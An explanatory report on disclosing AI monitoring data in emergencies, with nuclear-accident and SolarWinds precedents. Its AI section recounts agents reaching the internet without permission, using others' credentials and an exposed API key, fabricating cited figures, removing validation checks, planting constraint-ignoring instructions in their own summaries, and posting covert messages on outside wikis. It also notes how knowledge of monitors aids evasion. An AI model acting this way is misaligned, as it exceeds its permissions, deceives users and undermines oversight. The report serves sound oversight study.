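# Publishing AI monitoring data and threat assessments to prompt an emergency response: precedents and risks

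## What AI companies can see that others cannot, and the risks of publishing it

Companies that develop advanced AI collect monitoring data: logs, automated flags and incident files that record what their models do and what people do with them. From this data and from tests, a company can form a threat assessment, a reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a danger is. Emergency disclosure means publishing either the data or the assessment so that people outside the company act quickly. The practice is older than AI. Nuclear officials, security firms and intelligence agencies have all had to decide how much alarming private information to make public, and AI companies faced the same decision several times in 2025 and 2026.

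During a training run at OpenAI in September 2026, a model got onto the live internet, which the run was supposed to keep out of its reach. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known at that point, so someone inside had to decide whom to tell. If the model had accessed someone else's website, the owner would want to know. Other developers might have the same hole in their own systems. Governments and the public would also have an interest, but most readers of a press report would not know whether 15 minutes was fast or slow.

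### What the companies hold

Most of the material consists of automated flags. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's monitoring system has several layers, according to Business Today. Activation probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a human should step in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 2026 the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it also tracks flags for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended) throughout training, and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

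Companies also monitor their products in ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to infer from users' responses in real conversations that a model has done something wrong, including in ways nobody had thought to test for.

Some companies may not collect all of this. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked five developers about their safeguards on internal use. One company said its safeguards included logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. Another said its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm.

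An incident file records what someone found by following up a flag. OpenAI published six in September 2026, and IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises one that began with a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model found an exposed API key (a credential that lets software use a service) and used it without authorisation. It still could not get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source. The person who asked would have seen a number and a citation, and only the log showed that the model had used the key and made up the figures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).

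Capability tests, by contrast, measure what a model could do, whether or not it has done it yet. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not released, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its risk framework. That is a threat assessment in the strict sense, because no one had been hurt and the evidence was incomplete. Companies also test for bad conduct. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to provoke failures too rare to appear in normal traffic, and these audits have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked them.

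When an AI company bans an account for attempted hacking or fraud, it may hold the user's requests, the model's replies and the technical traces that link accounts to one another. Only the companies can directly measure how much of their own research AI now performs. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, and that outsiders can see little of this use.

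AI companies see far more than anyone else, but their view also has limits, and OpenAI is fairly open about them. Monitors may miss misbehaviour. Users, tasks and settings change, which makes models harder to compare. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the company from learning what the model would have done without it. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so test scores can overstate or understate the danger.

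### Who can do what with the information

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, lists researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general public as those the company has tried to inform. The organisations and individuals affected by an incident should come first on that list, because they have the most to do and the least time to do it.

Once notified, affected organisations can search their logs, cancel leaked credentials, clean up whatever an agent left behind and warn their own users. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that OpenAI had notified dozens of these organisations by 25 September, including governments and universities. One category of activity was "agent spam", in which models posted information on outside sites, for instance by using public wiki pages as shared message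 boards. Site owners can remove these posts once they are told about them. Some of those affected had never dealt with an agent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI statement about 53 cases in which images people had uploaded were posted elsewhere.

Other developers and security teams need to know how an incident happened much more than they need the names of its victims. For example, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had inserted stray instructions, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints, into summaries it wrote for continuing its work in a fresh context. IT-Online reports that 27 summaries were affected. Any developer whose agents write such summaries can now check them for similar instructions. When the danger is a human attacker, the useful details are indicators of compromise, which are technical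 traces such as file hashes or network addresses that defenders can use to check whether the same attacker has reached them.

Governments can investigate, warn their own agencies and, where the law allows, compel a company to produce records or stop. They can also help companies test their systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security flaws in it that an outsider could not have found by reading a press release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent produced an attack that worked about half the time. Some material suits only governments. Maheshwari and colleagues, for example, intend their indicators of insider threats mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

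The public can repair almost nothing, but people can change how they use a product and press companies and legislators to act. They can also form a view on whether development should continue at its present speed. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's argument that such decisions should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves".

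The four audiences need different things, so a company does not have to tell them all at once. In staged disclosure, it first gives a detailed account to those who can act, and tells the wider public later or in less detail.

### From a flag to an outside response

Six steps must succeed for a warning sign inside a company to lead to a useful response outside it. The company has to detect the event, judge it and tell someone, who then has to believe the company, be able to act, and act. Publication is the third step, and it achieves nothing if any of the others fails. As a rough illustration, if each step independently had an 80% chance of success, a warning sign would lead to action about a quarter of the time.

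Detection fails more often than the 15-minute alert might suggest. OpenAI learned of much of its agents' activity on outside websites from a retrospective review, which it expected to take months, and ETV Bharat reports that experts worry companies may not know of such actions as they happen. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found traces of some of this activity on the open web before OpenAI did and alerted the company, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). The activity Transluce found included a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website.

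Warning signs can be hard to judge because the people who see them may not be the people who know what they mean. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concedes in its account of the incident that the significance of what the team saw in May was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July response. OpenAI's September 2026 framework requires investigators to assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

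The next step is disclosure, measured by the disclosure lag, the time between learning of an incident and informing those affected or the public. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered the incidents it published on 16 September. OpenAI had known about the California earnings case since 25 May, 114 days earlier, and about the stray instructions in summaries since 9 August, 38 days earlier.

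Whether people believe what an AI company publishes depends on whether anyone can check it. In a letter published in September, Senator Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, outside bodies that are given access to a company's systems or records to check its claims. They may see monitoring systems, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

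Even a fully convinced reader may be unable to act. A website operator can search its logs if it has a date and a network address, but if it reads only that agents visited "dozens" of sites, it cannot tell whether its own was one of them. Private notices therefore matter more to operators than any announcement. The company also cannot make the recipient spend money and staff time on a warning that may come to nothing. The Department of Education did look into the matter, and Education Week quotes its finding of "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases".

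### Why a count of flags misleads

A company that wants to be open might publish how many alerts its monitors raise, but most of those alerts could be false. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a month and do something dangerous in 10 of them. If the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are correct.

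- True flags: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False flags: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Share of all flags that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A headline reporting 1,009 dangerous incidents would overstate the true number a hundredfold, and the monitor would have missed one of the ten real incidents. Comparisons over time would be even more misleading. If real incidents rose tenfold, to 100, the count would rise by only 8%, to about 1,090. If the company instead made the monitor more sensitive, so that it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless sessions, the count would roughly double even though the danger had not changed.

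Further review can greatly increase the share of flags that are real. If human reviewers threw out 98% of the false flags and kept all nine true ones, 29 cases would remain, and nearly a third of them would be real. A company that publishes a figure should therefore also publish the monitor's error rates and say how much checking has been done. The error rates are estimates, since a company can only count the incidents its monitor missed if it finds them some other way.

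Publishing a handful of well-investigated cases avoids false positives and shows readers that such incidents can happen, but it leaves out the total, so readers can't tell how often they happen. ITPro quotes OpenAI's warning that its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

### Panic, misuse and loss of trust

Panic, in the strict sense, is flight or hoarding out of proportion to the danger, judged by what people could reasonably have known at the time. Fear alone does not qualify. If thousands of people emptied their bank accounts because a lab had announced that its model was good at finding software flaws, with no sign that any bank was in trouble, that would be panic. A hospital that takes a system offline for a day after a warning, and finds nothing wrong, has been cautious, even if its patients are annoyed. People also use the word loosely.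 Education Week writes that the Hugging Face incident stirred "widespread panic" in the industry and beyond, but the reaction it describes is several competing labs making similar disclosures, which is closer to good behaviour. Without this distinction, every false alarm (a warning after which the danger does not occur) would look like panic in hindsight, and a company could always cite the public interest as a reason to keep quiet.

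Misuse is harm that somebody does with the published details. It is one kind of what Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* calls an information hazard, a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes the danger of specific data, such as a working recipe, from the danger of drawing attention to something, which can show a would-be attacker where to look even when the facts are already available. Publishing CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in full before the repair would have created the first danger. A bare announcement that agents of this type can be hijacked carries some of the second. Publishing details of the monitoring can also be hazardous, because anyone who knows exactly what triggers a flag can more easily avoid triggering one.

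False alarms can erode trust in a company's warnings, and given the base rates, even an honest company could easily produce many of them. Apparent self-interest can also erode trust, because a company that warns of its own model's power is also advertising the model. Financial Express, for example, presented OpenAI's new reporting framework as groundwork for a delayed stock-market listing. Readers therefore have a reason to discount even an accurate warning.

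Concealment that later comes to light probably does the most damage, because it also casts doubt on every earlier silence. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been a defensible reading of its rules at the time, but the company had also acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. Some places now have legal duties to report, but these did not settle every such case.

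Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A company that publishes at the first sign of a problem will raise more false alarms, but one that waits to be sure will sometimes look as if it was hiding something. Withholding technical detail guards against misuse, but it also removes the evidence a sceptic could use to check the claim. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, is an attempt to manage this last conflict. Under the terms that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then say how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

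## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: radiation warnings and the fear of panic

People near a damaged nuclear reactor cannot see or smell radiation, so they depend on those who can measure it. In Pennsylvania in 1979, officials gave contradictory advice, and far more people left than the governor had told to leave. In Japan in 2011, government bodies had hourly forecasts of where fallout would travel but did not publish them, and some residents fled in the same direction as the fallout. Officials feared panic in both accidents, but in Japan confusion over who was responsible seems to have contributed at least as much to the failure to publish.

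### The governor's advice at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, when a reactor lost coolant and part of its core melted. The company that ran the plant played down the accident. *Panic* (2002), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, recounts that company representatives did not tell residents, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". Some families left that day anyway. On Thursday the governor, Dick Thornburgh, said he saw no cause for alarm, even for pregnant women and small children.

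On Friday the advice changed several times. Senior staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended an evacuation based on incomplete and partly wrong information, and other officials tried to withdraw the recommendation. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Thornburgh shortly after 10 a.m. that nobody needed to evacuate. Hendrie did suggest that people within five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. Thornburgh then advised everyone within ten miles to stay inside. Somebody also set off a siren, and PBS reports that the person never came forward.

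Later that day, again on Hendrie's advice, Thornburgh went on television. "In the interest of taking every precaution", he advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area within five miles of the plant until further notice, according to Meyer, a reporter for the public broadcaster WITF.

About 144,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island, according to a telephone survey that Mountain West Research carried out for the NRC in July and August 1979. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) summarises the results. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 households, 1,000 of them within 15 miles of the plant, and estimated that 39% of the people living within 15 miles had left. On average they travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives. The estimate of 144,000 relies on what people remembered a few months later, and Budnitz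 notes that other surveys produced somewhat larger figures.

The number of people the advice covered is less certain. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that summarises research on the evacuation, puts it at about 3,400, while Three Mile Island Alert's *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island* gives 5,000. These figures imply that roughly 30 to 40 people left for every person Thornburgh had advised to go.

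Researchers call this an evacuation shadow, in which people leave even though they are outside the area or group that officials have told to leave. NIRS reports that the shadow at Three Mile Island was not expected to start fading until about 25 miles from the reactor. Families explain some of it, since young children do not evacuate alone. But if each of the 3,400 people told to leave had taken three relatives, the total would have been only 13,600, less than a tenth of those who left.

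### Whether the evacuees panicked

Writers still disagree about whether this was panic. The Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Panic at Three Mile Island* refers to "panic-stricken residents". Peter Sandman, who wrote about the news coverage in *At Three Mile Island* (Columbia Journalism Review, 1979) and later became a risk-communication consultant, believed that the public did not panic, though everyone kept expecting it to.

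Sandman seems to be right, at least if panic means flight out of proportion to what people could reasonably have known. Later estimates put the average radiation dose within five miles at about 9 millirems, less than a tenth of what a person receives from natural sources in a year, but nobody had that number on Friday. Residents knew that the governor had specifically reassured pregnant women on Thursday and advised them to leave on Friday, and that the reactor was not yet under control. Walter Cronkite opened the CBS news that night by describing a remote but real possibility of a meltdown.

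The advice also gave people outside the five-mile circle a reason to worry. If the air was unsafe for a four-year-old at 4.9 miles, the parents of a six-year-old at 5.1 miles would wonder why their own child was safe. Officials had set the cutoffs for age, pregnancy and distance as a precaution, but radiation does not stop at five miles, and the public had no dose figures to judge the cutoffs by.

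Time interviewed neighbours who reached opposite conclusions. One woman said she did not know what to believe, so she guessed that "the best thing is to go". Next door, Karl Krodel had his family's clothes ready to pack but would not leave until someone told him to, reasoning that if there was a danger, they had already been exposed on Wednesday. Neither sounds out of control. Leaving was also fairly cheap for most families, at an average of $198 per evacuating household, and it protected them against a danger that nobody could quantify.

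The distance people travelled is better evidence of overreaction, since NIRS notes that evacuees went much farther than people usually do in hurricanes and floods. But a family driving away from a reactor, unlike one heading for high ground in a flood, cannot tell when it has gone far enough and may keep going until it reaches relatives.

Thornburgh had decided against a general evacuation, partly because he expected panic. TribLive quotes him as saying that even a planned evacuation "can cause panic, injury and loss of lives". Evacuations can hurt people, particularly hospital patients and the very old, even when nobody panics. Treating panic and these other harms as the same risk makes it easy to assume that saying less is safer.

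Budnitz gives modest net losses of about $9 million for the population within 15 miles, including lost pay, lost business income and evacuation costs, and says that economic activity soon returned to normal. Emergency services struggled more, because nobody had formally declared an emergency and they were unsure who was responsible for what. The damage to trust is harder to measure. The woman who told Time that she was leaving had stopped believing the company's assurances that the plant was safe.

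### What the SPEEDI forecasts could show

Japan had built a system to give the sort of guidance that Pennsylvania lacked. The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) is a computer simulation of how radioactive material spreads through the air. The education and science ministry was in charge of it. According to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012), its purpose was to help people evacuate to safe areas.

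SPEEDI predicts doses from weather data and the amount of radioactive material escaping. The plant was supposed to send the release data automatically, but that link failed almost at once when an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. The government's Investigation Committee reports in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* that the earthquake cut the power to a relay device at the plant. The device had no battery backup because the plant's operator had found four months earlier that the connecting cable was too short and never finished connecting the battery. A battery would have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's data line also failed that afternoon.

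The centre that ran SPEEDI therefore assumed a release of 1 becquerel per hour, a tiny standard amount, and calculated hour by hour where it would go. The predicted concentration at any place is proportional to the amount released:

concentration = actual release rate × concentration on the 1-becquerel map

If the real release were 100 times larger than assumed, every value on the map would be 100 times larger too, as 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, explains. Such a map can show that one village would receive ten times as much as another, but not whether either amount would be dangerous. It also cannot predict when the reactor will release anything, so a forecast for 3 p.m. is useful only if material escapes at about then.

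The centre sent these maps to the relevant government bodies from the first day. None of them used the maps to plan evacuations or considered publishing them, because the maps did not show actual radiation levels. The committee thought that this missed the point, since the directions alone could have helped officials decide which way to send people. It compared the government's orders with the forecasts for the hours that followed:

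| Order | Forecast direction of any release |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: evacuate within 3 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north-west to north during the afternoon |
| 12 March, 18:25: evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then out to sea from 20:00 until 10:00 the next day, apart from one hour |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | South-west at first, then west to north-west from 13:00 until 02:00 |

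Unlike the committee, a separate investigation by Japan's parliament concluded that the forecasts were too uncertain to guide the first evacuations. This argument is strong for 11 and 12 March. The forecast direction was out to sea for most of that time, it changed repeatedly on the afternoon of the 12th, and nobody could predict the hour of the largest release from the reactors. Evacuating everyone within a circle around the plant is sensible when the wind may change at any moment.

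That argument is much weaker for 15 March. At 9 a.m. that day, instruments near the plant's main gate recorded 11,930 microsieverts per hour, so officials knew that a great deal of radioactive material was escaping. From 1 p.m. the forecasts pointed west to north-west for 13 hours. Officials could have advised people against travelling north-west that afternoon without knowing the exact dose. 6abc reports that later data proved the forecasts highly accurate, but officials could not have known this then and would have had to give the advice knowing that the wind might change.

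### The evacuees from Namie

The missing advice might have changed what happened in Namie, a town near the plant. On 12 March the town moved its offices to Tsushima, a district in its north-west, and told residents to go there or at least to get more than 10 kilometres from the plant, according to *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*. *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (Onishi and Fackler, 2011) reports that town officials had no guidance from Tokyo and expected the winter wind to carry any radiation south. Thousands of people spent three nights in Tsushima, where children played outside and some parents cooked rice with water from a mountain stream.

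Onishi and Fackler write that the wind was in fact blowing straight towards Tsushima, but the committee's maps suggest that it blew out to sea for most of the first night. The forecasts would have been most useful on 15 March. That morning Namie's mayor decided to move everyone farther inland, to the city of Nihonmatsu. The committee concluded that people who set off at around 3 p.m. probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

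That evening, a ministry monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts per hour in Namie. A person standing outside there would have reached the usual annual limit for the public, 1 millisievert, in about three hours. The ministry issued a press release about the reading the next day, but gave the wrong location and did not correct it for almost 11 months.

It is unclear how much harm the evacuees suffered. In late March, officials checked children's thyroid glands in three other municipalities where there was concern about exposure, and found none above the screening level. Those checks don't show what dose a child from Namie received in Tsushima or on the road. People in Namie lost the chance to make an informed choice because they learned about the forecasts only two months later.

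### Why the forecasts stayed unpublished

On 15 March, reporters asked the education ministry to release SPEEDI's predictions. Staff briefed the minister and his two deputies using a worst-case run, in which all the radioactive material escaped at once. It showed a highly radioactive cloud passing over the region the earthquake had just devastated. Publishing that map without a careful explanation could well have misled people, but the ministry also had the hourly maps, which needed much less explaining. The meeting ended without a decision.

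The next morning, the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, divided up the work of measuring and evaluating radiation. Nobody at his meeting mentioned SPEEDI. The ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, was now responsible for running the system and publishing its results, and told the commission so. The commission understood this to mean only that it could now run its own calculations. As a result, each organisation could believe for some time that publication was the other's job.

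On 23 March the commission worked backwards from radiation measurements to calculate the size of the release. It estimated that infants in some places outside the evacuation zone could have received high thyroid doses, and the government published the result that day, 12 days after the accident began. Bellona (2011) reports that Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said he first saw the data on 23 March and that officials had withheld them because they were incomplete and inaccurate. At about the same time, American officials published a radiation map from their own flights. They had first asked Japan to keep it confidential, but the education ministry asked them to release it.

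The hourly maps took much longer to publish. By mid-April the agencies had nearly agreed to release them to anyone who formally requested them, while withholding runs based on other assumptions for fear of confusing people. On 25 April Edano told the agencies to publish everything. They finished on 3 May, 53 days after the first forecasts.

There is little direct evidence that officials feared panic. The committee's interim report quoted someone at the ministry's 15 March briefing as warning of "unnecessary confusion", but the committee deleted the passage after others who were there effectively denied it. The clearest statement of the fear came from outside the government. On 18 March Hiroshi Niino, head of the Meteorological Society of Japan, asked the society's members not to publish their own forecasts, and later said the forecasts might have made ordinary people panic, according to WeatherWatch.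 At least one fellow professor objected. Onishi and Fackler's article, in a passage that Desdemona Despair reproduces, suggests less sympathetic motives: bureaucrats wanted to avoid criticism, and political leaders apparently feared having to enlarge the evacuation zone.

Publishing the maps alone would not have been enough. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* quotes a journalist, Brumfiel, who complained that officials handed reporters "crates and crates of numbers" with no explanation. Namie's officials needed to know which way the radioactive material was likely to travel that afternoon and how sure the forecasters were. Someone could have told them in a private call to the town hall before any press conference.

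### Research on panic in disasters

Sociologists who study disasters have found that people rarely panic. Clarke, who uses the word in its strict sense, reports that survivors often say they panicked, then describe something quite different. One survivor of a 1999 plane crash in Arkansas said "panic set in", but he had helped force open an exit and let several people out ahead of him.

Much of the evidence on panic comes from the Disaster Research Center, whose staff have studied floods, earthquakes and tornadoes since the mid-twentieth century. Its co-founder, E. L. Quarantelli, told Clarke that he would struggle to name more than a few marginal cases of panic from nearly 700 field studies. Researchers usually saw people helping those around them, starting with family and friends.

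In some disasters, people were not alarmed enough. Clarke describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed 165 people. When staff told customers in the crowded Cabaret Room to leave, most filed out calmly. Some began to scream and push, but only when smoke and fire entered the room. Clarke argues that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. An official who softens a warning to prevent panic could therefore make the outcome worse.

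Clarke acknowledges the main limit of this research, that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistical proof that panic is rare. Quarantelli's remark is an expert's summary of a large body of work, not a measured rate. The strict definition of panic also excludes much of what worries officials. If 144,000 people leave calmly and for understandable reasons, a sociologist will not count it as panic, even though the roads will be as full as if they had panicked.

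Leaders can also panic. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) distinguishes between elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, drawing partly on the authors' research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The Woods Hole article applies it to Fukushima and suggests that "elite panic" probably contributed to the failure over SPEEDI. It may have, but two organisations that each thought the other was in charge could have produced much the same result without any panic.

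### Bank runs, markets and software

The field studies mostly concern people who could see the danger and one another. Clarke explains their good behaviour by arguing that people in danger keep to the ordinary rule of helping whoever is next to them. That explanation does not cover depositors moving money on their phones, who have no one next to them to help.

Depositors and investors face different incentives from people in fires and earthquakes. Suppose a bank has lent out most of its money and can repay only 20% of its deposits today. A depositor who expects 25% to be withdrawn has a good reason to withdraw first, even if she is calm and believes the bank's loans are sound. If enough depositors reason this way, the bank will fail. Investors who expect others to sell have a similar reason to sell early. Clarke mentions that Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, worried about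 a rush to withdraw cash before the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail. Evidence from fires and earthquakes would have been little help in judging that risk. It is also little help in assessing the economic part of Ukraine's complaint in early 2022 that American warnings of an invasion were spreading panic.

A warning about a dangerous software flaw or an AI system that attacks computers is more like the warnings at Three Mile Island than a fire warning, because most people cannot see the threat or check whether it has reached them. They have to rely on announcements, which may conflict. The most likely overreaction is an evacuation shadow, in which a company warns the users of one product and thousands of organisations that don't use it also disconnect their systems. Each might be acting sensibly on what it knew, but the combined effect could be serious if many of them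 were hospitals or payment firms. Much of the disruption would fall on their patients and customers, unlike the disruption to a family that goes to stay with relatives for five days, which falls mostly on the family itself.

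## FireEye and SolarWinds, 2020: a company publishes its own breach

In December 2020 the American security firm FireEye announced that spies had broken into its network, and published data that other organisations could use to check their own computers. People near Three Mile Island had no similar way to verify what officials told them about the radiation. Five days after the announcement, FireEye traced the break-in to Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. The attackers had hidden a backdoor, a concealed means of access, in Orion's official updates. SolarWinds, which makes Orion, learned of the backdoor from FireEye.

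### From a phone alert to two disclosures

In late November an alert showed that one FireEye employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress that such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). Staff followed it up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the second phone. Over the following weeks more than 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock. They compared the intruders' traces with FireEye's records of 17 years of investigations and concluded that a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

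FireEye disclosed its breach on Tuesday 8 December. Its notice to investors, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces, went out at 4:01 p.m., a minute after the stock market closed. The intruders had taken the tools that FireEye's "red team" used to imitate attackers when testing customers' security. Security staff elsewhere had reason to worry, because in 2016 a group called the ShadowBrokers had taken hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and released them. *The Aftermath of the FireEye Hack*, by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, puts the resulting damage in the billions of dollars.

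FireEye did not know whether the thieves meant to use its tools or publish them, so it released more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that security software can use to spot the tools. Mandia later put the number at more than 500. In its technical post, FireEye (2020) also listed the known software flaws that organisations should fix to make the tools less effective. None of the tools relied on a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

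FireEye withheld some details. RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) noted that the company's first post did not say when it had detected the attack, and that Mandia did not name the government customers who interested the attackers. FireEye also could not yet explain how the intruders had got in. But the countermeasures were ready and did not depend on knowing how they had entered, so there was little reason to hold them until the investigation ended.

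Later that week, after exhausting nearly every other lead, FireEye's investigators took apart the Orion software on one of their SolarWinds servers and found the hidden code that explained the breach. They told SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December and published their findings the next day.

One day is very short notice compared with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, in which a researcher tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a repair or a deadline. That delay keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before users can fix it. Here the attackers had created the flaw and were already using it, so a long delay would mainly have kept the victims from finding out. The story was also already coming out. According to Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye reveals global SolarWinds supply chain attack*, the press had reported intrusions at the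 Treasury and a Commerce Department agency that Sunday, before FireEye's post appeared.

FireEye disclosed the theft about two weeks after discovering it and the backdoor after about a day, but detection took far longer. One altered file had carried a SolarWinds signature marking it as genuine since 24 March, 264 days before FireEye's second post, and none of the organisations that installed it had publicly raised the alarm. Mandia said the victims had no idea until the police or a business partner told them.

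### How indicators of compromise work

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, posted on 13 December 2020, came with a long list of indicators of compromise. The simplest was the file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single character almost always produces a completely different one.

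FireEye published the hash of an altered Orion file. Any administrator, even one who had never heard of FireEye, could calculate the hash of the same file on their own server and compare the two. The hash was 128 bits long, so an unrelated file had about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of matching it by accident. Administrators could also search their network logs for connections to the domain that the hidden code contacted.

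A match proves that she has the file FireEye examined, but not that the file is malicious. Thousands of organisations had a copy, so any skilled analyst could take it apart and check FireEye's claim that it accepted remote commands to copy files or disable services. In the meantime she could disconnect the server without having to believe anything FireEye said about who was behind the attack, which is much harder to check. SolarWinds said it had not verified the culprit's identity, and the US government did not attribute the activity to Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021.

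Outsiders used the indicators at once. *Sunburst*, a notice from the Australian incident-response group AusCERT, reports that the group gave its members the indicators on 14 December and was contacting those who might be running Orion.

A search that found nothing was weaker evidence than a match. The attackers often used separate servers for each victim, so a network address found at one company would be useless at another. FireEye therefore also described patterns of behaviour, such as one account logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later found that the same attackers had also broken in by routes unrelated to Orion, so an organisation without the altered file could still have been a victim.

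### The order to disconnect Orion

On the night of 13 December, CISA issued *Emergency Directive 21-01*, which told federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately. Agencies with the right expertise first had to copy the servers' memory or disks, because switching a machine off can destroy evidence. All agencies had until noon on Monday to report whether they had found the altered file and to confirm that they had disconnected the software. The directive included the file's hash, which FireEye had published on 13 December.

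CISA could demand this because federal law lets the government order agencies to take any lawful action to protect their information systems, and agencies must comply. The power does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or private companies. In its press release, CISA (2020) could only urge companies to check their own networks. Some industry bodies passed the message on. ASDWA's *CISA issues Emergency Directive in Response to SolarWinds Hack* (2020), written for officials who oversee drinking water, acknowledged that the directive applied to federal agencies but said its procedures deserved the water sector's close attention.

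The order turned out to be too broad. It covered every version from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1, the update SolarWinds was then recommending as the fix. CISA narrowed the list on 18 December, and its 6 January guidance named five versions that contained the backdoor. The recommended update was not one of them, so agencies that had already installed it had to disconnect a clean program that helped them monitor their own networks.

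CISA's caution was still reasonable. On the Sunday night, nobody outside SolarWinds had checked the update, and SolarWinds had just learned that spies had been inside its software build system. By early January the NSA had examined a later version and confirmed that the known malicious code was gone. Even then, CISA warned that the attackers probably knew Orion's code well enough to find other flaws in it. Losing a monitoring tool for a while, even if the copy was clean, was less harmful to an agency than leaving a backdoor running that could have given a foreign intelligence service its email and files.

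### How many organisations the attackers entered

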